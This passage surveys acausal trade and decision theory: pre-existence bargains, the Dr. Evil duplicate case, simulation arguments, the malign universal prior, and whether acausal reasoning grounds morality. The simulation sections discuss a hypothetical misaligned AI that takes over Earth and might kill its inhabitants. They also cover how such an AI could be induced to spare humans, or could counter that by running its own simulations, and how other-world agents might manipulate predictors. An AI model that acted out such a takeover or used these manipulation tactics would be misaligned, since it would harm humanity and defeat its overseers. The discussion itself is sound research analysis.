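Finally, the agents all have to settle on the same solution without communicating. Treutlein proves that any plan every agent likes at least as much as acting alone can be an equilibrium, given suitable beliefs about how the agents' choices are linked, so requiring an equilibrium doesn't rule out many plans. The hope is that other agents will notice the Nash solution because it follows from a few plausible axioms. Treutlein calls this a judgement of psychological plausibility.

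When agents don't know who else exists, Treutlein follows Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in weighting each type of agent by its prior probability. If two types can freely divide 9 units of gain, and one is eight times as probable as the other, the more probable type gets 8 units. This rule has the advantage that relabelling one type as two identical types doesn't change the result.

### When is there anything to trade?

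Oesterheld lists several conditions besides correlation. The other agents must care about what happens in the world, not only about their own actions or states of mind. They must also care about places where cooperators live. Somebody has to be able to find out what they value and act on it, and cooperating has to leave everyone better off than not cooperating.

The last condition fails if one ruler wants only paperclips, another wants only staples, and each has a hundred tons of steel. Every ton that one ruler uses for the other's goal is a ton they can't use for their own. The trade is 1 for 1 instead of 1 for 3, so neither has a reason to make it.

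Direct opponents can sometimes gain by cooperating. Oesterheld cites the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities for and against gun control should both cut some of their spending. If each side withdrew $1 million, the balance between them would stay the same, and they would have $2 million for a cause they both support. Oesterheld similarly thinks evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) should make people less keen to promote their own moral views at the expense of others', since promoting them this way is evidence that people with other views are doing the same.

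Cooperation can also serve terrible goals. If sadists who reason alike play a game in which the prizes are hours of torture, each does best by cooperating, which leads to more torture. Anyone who thinks some values deserve no help needs a moral reason for excluding them, because decision theory doesn't provide one.

The most practical objection is that we know almost nothing about what distant civilisations value. In the two-civilisation example, a 40% chance that the other side wants your 3 units makes the gift worth 1.2 units in expectation, which is still more than you give up. A 30% chance makes it worth only 0.9, which is less than you give up. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile. If someone tried to satisfy them but didn't know that people get bored, they might fill the universe with repetitions of one pleasant experience. We could make similar mistakes about aliens.

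Oesterheld gives several replies. If the values that evolve elsewhere are similar to one another, an action that fails to benefit the agents we had in mind will probably benefit others. We can also leave most of the work to our descendants, who will know more, and concentrate for now on making sure that they think well about cooperation. We don't know how common our own values are either, and since people on Earth already disagree widely, other values are probably about as common as yours.

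This last reply matters a great deal because Treutlein shows that the gains from cooperation shrink quickly if each side thinks the other is rare. In one model, two types of agent have equal resources, and the benefit to each cause grows with the square root of what is spent on it. If each type thinks half of all other agents belong to the other type, cooperation leaves both about 41% better off. If each thinks only a quarter do, the gain is about 5%, and at a tenth it is about 0.6%. The gains fall more slowly if the benefit grows with the logarithm of spending.

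### Bargains made before you had your values

A bargain that is fair when you make it can look bad once you know more. Oesterheld imagines two agents who reason alike and will soon share control of a distant cake machine. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Each can then send one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other, but they don't yet know which flavour the machine makes.

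Suppose the two flavours are equally likely, and a cake is worth 2 to an agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other. Each agent can expect 1.5 from keeping their own cake and 1.8 from always swapping. If they send everything to whoever prefers that flavour, each can expect 2.2, because half the time they get 2.2 cakes worth 2 each. But if they adopt this plan and the machine makes vanilla, the strawberry lover must send the cake away and get nothing. Oesterheld thinks both agents should commit to the plan in advance and keep to it, as with the counterfactual mugging.

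Both agents always knew which cake they liked. On a stronger version of updatelessness, you should ignore even that kind of knowledge and honour the bargain you would have made before you knew your values. Armstrong (2017) argues against such pre-existence deals in *Acausal trade*. Suppose Omega tells you there was an even chance that someone with radically different values, which you find stupid, would have been born instead of you. Should you now do something for those values?

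Armstrong thinks it can't, because you have nothing to gain. Someone who expects to meet predictors can benefit from becoming updateless beforehand, but nobody can do this before they exist. You already have your values from the first moment you exist, and by those values you only lose from the deal. Armstrong compares it to insurance that always arrives too late.

You may still have a reason to keep the deal if you might be a simulation that someone created to negotiate it, or if enough other agents would enforce it. Armstrong regards the deal as ordinary acausal trade if worlds in which you never existed are real and you care about what happens in them.

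A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) could object that the same test would stop you from paying Omega in the counterfactual mugging if you had never thought about such games before. Armstrong accepts this and thinks you shouldn't pay in that case. But even someone who would pay has a reason to treat pre-existence deals differently. In the mugging, you want money however the coin lands, so you can use one utility function to score both outcomes. In a pre-existence deal, you don't yet know your values, so you can't score the outcomes unless you adopt a rule for comparing one set of values with another.

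A participant in an online discussion of UDT raised the same problem. They found it suspicious that the theory goes back to a state of knowledge in which you may not know who you are, while keeping your present utility function. They considered combining the utility functions you might have had, but knew of no standard way to do it. They concluded that you would also have to go back to an earlier set of preferences, including preferences about how your values should develop.

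The participants discussed what one of them called "moral muggings". You want paperclips, but you live in a world where paperclips are hard to make and lollipops are easy. A lollipop maximiser says it had committed to giving you all its resources if paperclips had been the easy ones, provided that you would do the same for it. Suppose each of you can make 10 of the easy item or 1 of the hard one, and that both worlds were equally likely. Before you knew which world you were in, you could have expected 5.5 paperclips without the deal and 10 with it, since the deal would give you 20 in one world and none in the other. UDT therefore recommends handing over everything you have.

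Another participant objected that an agent like this will get mugged everywhere. The first replied that nobody has to accept every such deal, and that it would be "nuts" to hand your resources to a pain maximiser just because pain had turned out to be easier to make than pleasure. The ordinary conditions for trade can explain some of these refusals. If you dislike a unit of pain as much as you like a unit of pleasure, your expected value with the same numbers is zero with or without the deal. But if you mind pain only half as much, the deal raises your expected value from 2.75 to 5, and you would need some other reason to refuse.

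In a separate exchange, the outcome depended on the prior. AIs on Earth and on an alien planet are both instructed to promote the welfare of creatures on whatever world they come from. The AIs in the alien world will get a utopia worth 1 if AIs with this instruction follow a certain plan, which might kill everyone on Earth. An AI on Earth that refused could build a utopia worth 10. But if the alien world has a million times as many AIs, an AI that ignores where it is will value the plan at about 1 and refusing at about 0.00001.

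One participant suggested letting the AI update on facts that determine what its instruction refers to, while staying updateless about everything else. Those facts are hard to separate from the rest if a world's weight can also be read as how much one cares about that world.

Under a universal prior over possible values, the terms of a pre-existence deal would depend on how briefly each party's values can be written down. If your values take three more bits to write down than someone else's, theirs are eight times as probable, so they would get 8 of every 9 units of gain under the Harsanyi–Selten rule. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is probably much shorter than a full statement of what humans want. If it were 100 bits shorter, paperclips would count about 10^30 times as much as everything we care about.

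Complicated values would do better under a prior over worlds, since a short program can produce a world in which complicated creatures evolve. But one would have to decide which kind of prior to use, and both kinds depend on the choice of universal computer.

In the counterfactual mugging, the prior determines only how likely you were to win or lose, but in a pre-existence deal it also determines whose values count and by how much. Choosing a prior for such a deal is therefore partly a moral decision. If your prior gave sadists some weight, you would owe them something under the deal even after learning that none had ever existed.

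## What changes if we may be living in a simulation?

In most of the cases so far, your loss helped a copy that your act couldn't affect causally. This changes if you may be a copy yourself. Suppose someone simulates you to find out what you would do, then rewards or punishes the simulated person for it. If you are that person, your choice causes the reward or punishment, so even a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) has to take it into account. In Newcomb's problem, thinking you might be the predictor's simulation gave you a reason to take one box, but only if you cared about the real person's money. Here the simulated person gets the reward, so you have a reason to seek it even if you are selfish.

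### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The standard example comes from Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he gets a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force writes that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base. The two have exactly the same experiences, so Dup is reading the same letter. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him.

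Elga thinks Dr. Evil should now consider himself equally likely to be Dr. Evil or Dup. If destroying the Earth is worth 10 to him, surrendering 0 and torture −100, then refusing to surrender has an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 100 = −45. He should therefore surrender, even though nobody can reach his base.

In the argument for an even split, researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin that lands heads 10% of the time. The toss has no effect on the duplication, so when Al wakes up, he should give heads a probability of 10%, and learning that he was Al wouldn't change that. In a second case, the researchers let only Al wake up after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes up should still give heads 10%, because somebody was going to wake up with these memories either way. All three judgements can be right only if, in the first case,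 Al gives 5% each to "heads, and I am Al" and "heads, and I am the duplicate", and 45% each to the two possibilities with tails.

Critics reply that the last judgement assumes what Elga wants to prove, because the probability of heads is 10% only if Al already splits his confidence evenly between being the original and being the copy. If he had been 80% confident of being the original, then learning that only one person had woken up should have raised his probability of heads to about 31%. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, also objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse uncertainty with risk and lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

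Elga applies the principle only to duplicates in the same world as you. It doesn't require you to take seriously the possibility that you are a brain in a vat in some other possible world. Dr. Evil has to worry because he knows the Force is honest, so he is sure that Dup exists.

Even with that limit, the principle implies that the fate of the Earth could depend on who builds the most duplicates, which seems wrong and makes Elga uncomfortable. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by building 998 duplicates of himself and arranging to torture any that surrendered. He would then be one of a thousand people with the same experiences, with a 99.8% chance of being one of his own duplicates, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could have responded by building thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil by building millions.

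The letter is also a threat. The Force has no reason to create Dup if it expects Dr. Evil to refuse, so a follower of updateless decision theory might refuse for the same reason as in the blackmail cases. A follower of causal decision theory who has already read the letter gives in.

### Acting as if in base reality

If simulated people with experiences like ours greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, we are probably simulated too. In the 2026 sequence that also discusses UDASSA, Matolcsi argues that we should still usually act as if we were in base reality, rather than devote ourselves to pleasing the simulators, because we have most of our influence in base reality.

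Suppose there is one of you in base reality and a million in simulations. The one in base reality lives at a time when its choices affect the future of a billion star systems. Each simulated copy affects the equivalent of at most one star system. If you all act alike, you affect a billion systems through base reality and at most a million through the simulations. So at least 99.9% of your influence is in base reality, although you have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being there.

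This result doesn't require acausal influence. A follower of causal decision theory would multiply a one-in-a-million chance by a billion systems and get 1,000, compared with about 1 for the simulations. But the result does depend on caring what happens to those systems. Someone who cares only about their own future has good reason to wonder what the simulators want, since that person is almost certainly simulated.

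Matolcsi calls the argument a reverse Pascal's wager: the gods almost certainly exist, but the stakes are much higher if they don't, so you should act as if they didn't.

With these numbers, the argument fails if each simulated person could win more than 1,000 star systems from the simulators. In an earlier post, *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) had rejected the argument for a similar reason: the simulators' universe might be vastly bigger than ours, so even a tiny slice of it could be worth more than everything we can see.

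Matolcsi later argued that we should probably act the same way whether or not we are in a simulation. The simulations with the most at stake are probably those that help simulators decide which civilisations to trade with acausally. To get anything from the simulators, we would have to show that we would have something to offer if we were in base reality and they were simulated. A civilisation that wipes itself out, or loses control to an AI, has nothing to offer. So we should protect our future and keep our options open, as we should in base reality.

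The answer depends on a guess about why anyone would simulate us. In 2024, Matolcsi had no clear idea what simulators might expect of humans and found it a little suspicious that the simulators' existence should make no practical difference.

### Would a simulation of us serve acausal trade?

Tom Davidson defends the guess in the title of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. Our period comes just before civilisation can make binding deals, so a simulation of it would show who ends up in power, what they value and whether they are willing to trade. Acausal traders need to know this about partners they can never contact. Others might simulate us for entertainment or to study history, but Davidson expects them to sell what they learn to traders in their own universe, who could then run fewer simulations themselves.

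Commenters raised several doubts. People often produce information that would be useful to others without selling it. Entertainers might run an event ten times and keep the most exciting version, from which traders would learn little about how such events usually turn out. And some simulations might take place after everyone had settled their trades.

A more basic doubt is whether acausal trade happens at all. One commenter pointed out that every known decision theory has serious problems, so we can't be confident that the right one supports acausal trade. Davidson's side replied that several plausible theories support it, and that even followers of causal decision theory can trade through simulations, since a simulated agent's choice directly causes its reward. For trade to happen, it would be enough for some powerful agents to follow one of these theories.

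The same commenter worried about free riders. There are too many civilisations for each to simulate more than a sample, so a civilisation might accept what others give to civilisations like it and give nothing itself. The reply was that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each should appear in about a million simulations on average. Simulators could then reward only civilisations that they see rewarding others. Nobody showed that civilisations would settle on that rule.

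### A proposal to simulate AIs

Matolcsi's 2024 post proposes a trade of this kind. Suppose humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares its goals and settles much of the universe. It could then simulate many civilisations that are about to build powerful AI, in enough detail that a newly created AI couldn't tell it was in a simulation. In some of these simulations, an AI with other goals takes over. If it spares the humans and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. It must make this change before it is intelligent enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. Otherwise it gets nothing, or at best a computer to run on.

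An AI that has just taken over in base reality would know that it might be in one of these simulations. Suppose it wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, and sparing the Earth would gain it ten planets if it is in such a simulation and lose it one if it is not. If the probability that it is in a simulation of this kind is p, sparing the Earth has an expected gain of 10p planets and an expected loss of 1 − p, so it should spare the Earth if p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

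Most of the AI's influence is in base reality, but that doesn't justify dismissing the offer. This choice puts only one planet at stake there and ten in the simulation, since the AI can still take the rest of the universe after sparing the Earth.

Nate Soares objected in the comments that the number of simulations doesn't matter. If humans succeed in 20% of worlds and each success runs one simulation that gives the AI ten planets, a policy of sparing the Earth gains the AI 0.2 × 10 = 2 planets on average and loses it 0.8. If each success instead runs a thousand simulations that each give a hundredth of a planet, the AI is 99.6% likely to be in a simulation, but the average gain and loss are the same. An AI that cares about the real universe should consider only the total it is given across all the simulations. Matolcsi agreed that this was true of an ideal agent but still wanted many simulations,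 because the first AI to take over might follow something more like CDT and take into account whether it is probably in a simulation.

Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on Matolcsi's post, pointed out that the AI could run simulations too, as in Dr. Evil's defence. Suppose humans win in 1% of worlds and run a million simulations each time. If the AI ran ten million in each world where it won, a young AI would have only about a 0.1% chance of being in a simulation run by humans. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources compared with the reward offered to the AI, so the AI would have to outbid humans who care much more about the Earth than it does about one planet.

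Unlike the Philosophy Defense Force, Matolcsi wants to avoid threats. The AI should be glad that the simulators created it even if it refuses the deal, so it has no reason to resist as a matter of policy. The simulated humans raise a harder moral problem. Matolcsi would prefer them to be unconscious or played by willing actors, and otherwise wants to give them an afterlife good enough that they are grateful to have existed.

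### Could anyone afford to save us in particular?

Soares mainly objected that being unsure whether humanity will succeed doesn't mean that it succeeds in a reasonable share of quantum branches. If we fail, the outcome may have been nearly fixed in advance, and saving us might have taken 75 lucky coin tosses. The surviving branches would then have about 2^(−75) of the weight of the others, so they would have to give up about 4 × 10^22 stars to offer the AI the equivalent of one star here.

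Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt thought this was far too pessimistic. Greenblatt noted that Soares's birth had depended on quantum chance. If Soares's work reduces the risk by even one part in ten billion, a very small amount of luck can change the outcome with a probability far above 2^(−75). Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses would probably be enough fifty years earlier, when they could change who was born, but doubted they would be enough just before the end. The people in branches that split off that early would be less like us, though, and would have many more doomed populations to rescue.

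Soares also argued that survivors wouldn't know which AI to reward. They might imagine countless civilisations that look plausible but hardly ever occur, and every bit of information they lack about us doubles the number of candidates. If they set aside a billion planets and lack 20 bits, they can offer each of about a million candidates about a thousand planets. If they lack 40 bits, they can offer each only about a thousandth of a planet, too little to make an AI give up a whole one.

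Matolcsi replied that the civilisations running simulations don't have to identify our AI, as long as it can't rule out being one of the AIs they simulate. If half of civilisations avoid an AI takeover and each of those runs two simulations, there are two simulated AIs for every one that takes over in base reality. An AI that knew only this should think it 2/3 likely that it was simulated. Our AI would also know many details, such as the strength of gravity on its planet and the name of its creator, but it couldn't tell whether they were more typical of real worlds or simulated ones, so they shouldn't change its estimate.

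The two disagreed so strongly that they began drawing up a $100 bet for a panel of judges to settle. While they were working out the terms, Soares conceded the point. The survivors could look for planets where life had evolved naturally, wait until the inhabitants were about to launch an AI, and make their offer to that AI. These civilisations would be real, so the survivors wouldn't have to guess what real ones were like.

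Another commenter, dxu, still thought Matolcsi was wrong. dxu argued that most histories simulators could invent don't occur in any quantum branch, so an AI whose world fits the laws of physics well has evidence that it isn't in an invented one. Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence this way would be hard, but thought this didn't matter because simulators could use real aliens. He expects a different deal to be more common, in which an AI stores copies of its makers and sells them to aliens it meets. Some of those aliens might want to give us a good life, while others would have other purposes.

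The offer also has to cover more than one planet, because sparing the Earth might delay the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi estimates that each year of delay could reduce what the AI can reach by up to one part in a hundred million. That loss is far more than ten planets, though still a small share of what the survivors would own.

### Would the survivors pay?

By the time anyone has to hand over planets, they will know that they survived. They will be in the same position as someone who has lost Omega's coin toss, because the policy benefited worlds they know they aren't in.

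Matolcsi feared that a future self, after a million years of safety, would decide that the planets had better uses, and so wanted to commit in advance to handing them over. Dai replied in the comments on the post that nothing we can do today would bind those future selves, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comics when they grow up. Matolcsi thought an adult might well honour a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their wealth on toys. But Dai pointed out that extra money matters less to us the more we have, whereas a future utilitarian might value every extra planet as much as the first, and would then mind giving up even that tiny share.

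Someone who wants to save people in other branches doesn't need a commitment. Matolcsi argues that a few such people could provide the planets the deal requires. But a strict total utilitarian would refuse, because the deal means giving up several planets to save one.

### Can simulators exploit the universal distribution?

In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that reasoners in other worlds could manipulate anyone who relies on the universal distribution. Suppose you use it to predict what a camera will record next, and you base important decisions on the predictions. The intended explanation of the recording is a program that generates our universe and then locates the camera. Another program might generate a simple universe where intelligent life evolves, and read its output from a simple location there. The inhabitants could work out which locations are likely to be read, simulate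 universes like ours, find your camera and write its recording at those locations. Correct predictions would lead you to trust their program, and they could then insert a false one when it would make you do what they want.

The core of the argument in Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) is that many programs contain agents with preferences, and that these agents will try to influence the distribution and be able to do so effectively.

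Whether the manipulators win depends on how many bits each program needs. Here are some made-up figures:

| Honest program | Bits | Manipulators' program | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of our universe | 50 | Laws of their universe | 50 |
| Location of the camera | 60 | Location of the output | 20 |
| | | Chance that they try this (about 1 in 1,000) | 10 |
| | | Choosing your camera among all possible targets | 20 |
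| Total | 110 | Total | 100 |

The manipulators' program has 1,024 times the weight of the honest program. If choosing your camera took 35 bits instead of 20, the honest program would have 32 times the weight of the manipulators' program. Observations can't correct the error in advance, because both programs predict the same recording until the manipulators intervene.

This would also affect the argument for accepting losses on behalf of copies. An agent that used these weights might pay $100 because the most likely programs predicted that a copy would gain $10,000, even though manipulators had chosen what those programs would output.

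The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* that the inhabitants of a computer program could influence the universal distribution but couldn't predict its users by simulating them, because no program can calculate the distribution. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but nostalgebraist argues that they couldn't influence the approximation, because it would favour fast programs and a program that generates a whole universe before predicting anything is extremely slow.

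The simulators would also have trouble keeping up. If they simulated a universe where someone was running the program that generates their own world, the simulation would have to contain a slower copy of that world. By the time they saw which output mattered, their own world might have produced it long ago.

A commenter replied that the manipulators don't need an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how to win its trust without cloning the government and the other nine. On this view, an idealised argument can ignore the impossibility of an exact calculation. But nostalgebraist answered that a small departure from an ideal can sometimes change the whole result. For example, the layer of slow air next to an aeroplane's wing is very thin, but an engineer who leaves it out will get the forces on the wing badly wrong.

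Other critics doubt that the inhabitants could find the right place to write their message. In a standard model of these programs, the inhabitants get no information about what the program outputs, and for every program that turns a given event into a 1, there is an equally simple one that turns it into a 0. Even if they knew that someone was running their program because its predictions had been accurate, the safest way to keep it running would be to carry on as normal. Defenders reply that the inhabitants can try many locations at once and need to succeed only rarely, because the competing programs, which happen to match a camera's recording without anyone trying, are rarer still.

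Some participants think the universal distribution itself has received too much attention. Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) says the problem doesn't depend on that distribution, because any predictor that puts most of its probability on being in a simulation has to predict what its simulators will show it next, whatever prior it started with.

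In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than before. He sees some support for it in the fact that the universal distribution gives no special weight to worlds in which something is computing the predictions. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of it, so ignoring this looks like a mistake that others could exploit. Wyeth has many reservations about whether such an attack would work. A commenter expects the argument to fail once someone tries to state it precisely, and adds that any machine we could build would have to approximate the distribution, in which case the argument might not apply.

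## Does moral behaviour need any of this reasoning?

Someone who already cares about people in other quantum branches can give up planets to save them without any commitment or trade. Ordinary moral behaviour may not need acausal reasoning either. Such reasoning could justify morality by giving even a selfish person a reason to behave well, or extend it by giving people who care about others a reason to do more for them. Or it could just agree with morality in some cases, by recommending acts we already have good reasons to perform.

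Three examples help tell these apart. A dying friend gives you her piano after you promise to burn her diaries unread, and nobody will ever know whether you did. An election is coming, and voting would take an hour of your evening. A stranger who can never repay you has collapsed in an empty street.

### Choosing for everyone in your position

In *Good and Real*, Drescher tries to derive an "ought" from an "is". The argument builds on Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where Drescher thinks you should leave the $1,000 behind even though you can already see the million in the large box. If that is rational, it can be rational to act for the sake of a goal you can't cause. Drescher calls the link between the act and its goal a subjunctive relation, which is somewhere between causation and correlation. If other people decide as you do, how they treat you may depend on your choice in this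 way. So even if you are self-interested, you could have a reason to treat others as you would like them to treat you.

A player can cooperate without thinking of themselves and the other player as one agent. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, Drescher and Yudkowsky share some abstract reasoning about such games, but that reasoning doesn't favour either player, and Drescher wants points for himself. He therefore prefers to start as one self-interested player, conclude that Yudkowsky will cooperate if Drescher does, and cooperate for that reason.

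The result resembles Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law, which requires you to act only on a rule that you could will everyone to follow. But the two can lead to different choices. Suppose 100 farmers share a pasture. A farmer who grazes fewer sheep loses $1 but improves the grass by 5 cents' worth for each of the 100, themselves included. If they all hold back, each ends up $4 better off. Kant's test seems to require holding back, since no farmer could want everyone to overgraze. On Drescher's reasoning, a selfish farmer should hold back only if more than 20 farmers, including that one, will choose the same way, because 20 farmers holding back improves the grass by just $1 for each farmer. Kant's rule also applies whatever you want, unlike Drescher's argument, which starts from your desires.

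One reviewer of the book couldn't see why a subjunctive relation should count for more than a correlation unless it was a kind of causation. Dai thought the argument had a fatal flaw because it overlooked a difference in incentives between Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. A predictor gains nothing if you choose badly, but another player gains by finding a way to defect while you cooperate. One reply is that looking for such a way is itself a choice that similar players make alike, so it already counts as defecting. That may be enough for two people who have studied the argument, but it is less help with the many people you could cheat who have never heard of it.

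### Alexander's moral law

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to derive a complete moral law from acausal trade in *The Hour I First Believed*, a half-serious essay for April Fools' Day 2018. It begins with two superintelligent AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks. If both know that the first would win a war 60% of the time, they can avoid the losses of fighting by merging into one AI that values paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

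Superintelligences in different universes can't meet, but Alexander supposes that they can predict one another by working out what the simplest universes contain. Each would gain by joining a pact whose members replace their own values with an average of everyone's, weighted by strength. Alexander then suggests treating strength like the coin toss in the counterfactual mugging. Each member might have been weak, so each agrees to give weak members full weight, provided that they would have done the same had they been strong. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which is close to what utilitarians take morality to be.

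The same reasoning applies to a rich person and a poor one who could each have been born in the other's place. If a gift lowers the rich person's welfare by 1 unit and raises the poor person's by 50, a policy of giving had an expected value of ½ × 50 − ½ × 1 = 24.5 units for each of them before birth.

Whether members of unequal strength would agree to share equally depends on what they want, though. Suppose one controls 90 galaxies and another controls 10, and each was equally likely to be in either position. If the value of galaxies to their owner grows with the square root of their number, each member's expected value is about 6.3 without sharing and 7.1 with an equal split, so both would have agreed to share before knowing their positions. An AI that values every galaxy equally would expect 50 galaxies either way, so it would have had no reason to agree.

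The pact also averages whatever its members value. If most civilisations lose control to AIs with goals like making paperclips, the average will give those goals a lot of weight and may not look much like morality. A strong member has to keep a bargain from before it knew it was strong, a step that critics of updateless decision theory reject. Someone who accepts all this has a reason to be moral, but that reason depends on much more than self-interest.

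### Norms that strangers could agree on

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argues in *Acausal Normalcy* (2023) that civilisations that can't interact will mostly settle on shared norms by reasoning, without running computationally demanding simulations of one another. If we simulated aliens who were simulating us, our simulation would have to include their simulation of us, which would include our simulation of them, and so on. Critch points to Payor's lemma, a short result in logic, to show that reasoning can avoid this regress.

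Let x be the statement that everyone follows a certain norm, and let □x mean that someone can prove x. Suppose the civilisations will follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would be enough to make x true. In symbols, □(□x → x) → x. It then follows that they will follow the norm:

1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because anyone who can prove x can use line 1 to prove what follows from it.
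3. □(□x → x) → x, by the supposition.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because line 4 is now a proved result.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof works for any norm that civilisations approach in this way, including a terrible one, so it doesn't settle which norms they will choose. Critch guesses that they will respect boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's home or a country's border, and cross them only with consent. Such boundaries are easier to agree on than, say, a fashion in clothes, because very different beings could notice them. Critch thinks moral philosophers have been looking for roughly these kinds of norms all along, and that acausal reasoning pushes us a little further towards familiar values such as honesty, non-violence and charity.

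A commenter asked why civilisations wouldn't just merge their values, as in Alexander's pact. Critch replied that merging needs boundaries too. An agent might exaggerate its preferences before a merger, for example, so the others would need rules about whether and how to merge with it. Another commenter doubted that the norms would look so human, suggesting that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we can't guess, or might already regard us as defectors because of how we treat animals.

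Many people already accepted the norms Critch has listed so far. We would expect this if acausal reasoning supports ordinary morality, but also if people imagining an agreement among aliens fill in their own values. Critch doesn't expect the norms to be compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

### Reasons that don't need distant agents

The simplest alternative is to care about other people, which decision theory allows. In *Reasons for Altruism*, Schmidtz points out that the instrumental model of rationality doesn't assume that people care about anyone's welfare, even their own. On that model, wanting to help a stranger can be just as rational as preferring, in David Hume's example, the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger.

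In the prisoner's dilemma used in earlier sections, cooperating lowers your payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever they do. If you value their payoff more than half as much as your own, you should cooperate even under causal decision theory (CDT), whether or not they are like you.

People can have this kind of concern for different reasons. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, distinguish wanting to help someone for their sake from wanting to help them for your own. *Cooperation Without Kindness or Strategy* describes two monks in a prisoner's dilemma who each think of both prison sentences as happening to them, so each chooses whatever makes the total time in prison shortest. They look kind to an outsider, but they are acting out of self-interest, because each monk's idea of himself includes the other.

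If you care less than this about the other player, acausal reasoning can still make a difference. If you value their payoff at 30% of your own, that isn't enough by itself to justify cooperating. But under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should cooperate if the other player matches your choice more than about 62% of the time. A selfish player would need a match rate above 75%.

Selfish people also have ordinary reasons to cooperate when they expect to meet again. If the other player cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again, defecting gains you 1 now and loses you 1 in every later round. Cooperating is better for you if there is always more than a 50% chance of another round. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* adds that people feel grateful and indebted to those who have helped them, even when the situation isn't a neat repeated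 game. According to Edge's *The Cost of Cooperating*, selfish people sometimes cooperate more than others because they are better at seeing when it will benefit them, but people also often cooperate without a selfish motive.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest without relying on repeated games. He recommended becoming a constrained maximiser, someone who keeps a fair bargain with similar people even when cheating would bring a greater gain. Constrained maximisers benefit because others are willing to deal with them, so others must be able to recognise their disposition.

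Suppose the people you meet are constrained maximisers who judge your character correctly with probability p. They cooperate if they think you are one too and otherwise defect. If you are one, and can tell when they are about to defect, you get 2 when they judge you correctly and 1 when they don't, or 1 + p on average. If you are a cheat, you get 3 when you fool them and 1 when you don't, or 3 − 2p on average. Being trustworthy is better if p is above two-thirds. The benefit comes through ordinary cause and effect, as it does for Parfit's hitchhiker when the driver reads his face.

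Carlsmith questions whether having a good disposition makes it rational to act on it. Suppose Eccentric Ed offers you $10 million to press a button that will make you want to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" in the next four hours. Pressing the button is rational, but it is much less clear that tearing out your hair is rational once you have the money. And if you had foolishly turned Ed down, it would be absurd to tear out your hair just because accepting would have been rational.

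Gauthier's theory goes further, because it requires you to keep an agreement you *would* have made in a bargaining session that never took place. Gauthier argued that keeping it brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. Carlsmith finds this attractive but doesn't see why it should matter to an egoist. Gauthier also has to justify going back to one particular bargaining session, much as updateless decision theory (UDT) has to justify its choice of prior.

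### The promise and the vote

If your dying friend was a good judge of character and would have given the piano only to someone she expected to burn the diaries, you are in the position of Parfit's hitchhiker. Gauthier and followers of functional decision theory (FDT) or UDT can all tell you to burn the diaries.

But suppose your friend would have given the piano to anyone who made the promise. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares imagines a sister of Omega, called Omicron, who fills both of Newcomb's boxes whatever you are going to do. A follower of FDT takes both, because leaving one behind gains them nothing. By the same reasoning, your friend's trust gives a selfish person no reason to burn the diaries, since being trustworthy didn't get them the piano. Concern for their reputation doesn't give them a reason either if nobody will know what they did.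 They might hope that similar agents elsewhere are keeping promises that matter to them, but that is very speculative.

The simplest reason to burn the diaries is that you promised. According to *Altruism Versus Self-Interest*, moral philosophers from Kant and Mill to Rawls and Gauthier have mostly treated concern for one's own interests as separate from morality. If they are right, looking for a hidden benefit before accepting the duty is a mistake. A sceptic can still fairly ask where the duty comes from, but acausal reasoning doesn't answer that question in this case.

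The reason to vote is that it does a great deal of good in expectation, even under CDT. Voting looks like a more promising case for acausal reasoning because many people face the same choice, but Matolcsi thinks people new to FDT and EDT often wrongly conclude that their decision settles what thousands of similar voters do. If that argument is what gets you to vote, your decision correlates only with those of the tiny handful of people who also reason about FDT.

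Suppose your vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election, and the better candidate would benefit each of 100 million people by $1,000. The expected benefit of your vote to everyone is $100 billion divided by ten million, or $10,000. If you value other people's gains at 1% of your own, voting is still worth about $100 to you for an hour of your time.

A purely selfish voter can expect to gain only a hundredth of a cent from one vote. If an hour spent voting is worth $10 to them, their decision would have to bring out about 100,000 votes for their candidate to make voting worthwhile. Some of the people who reason as they do will support the other side, so even more of them would have to vote.

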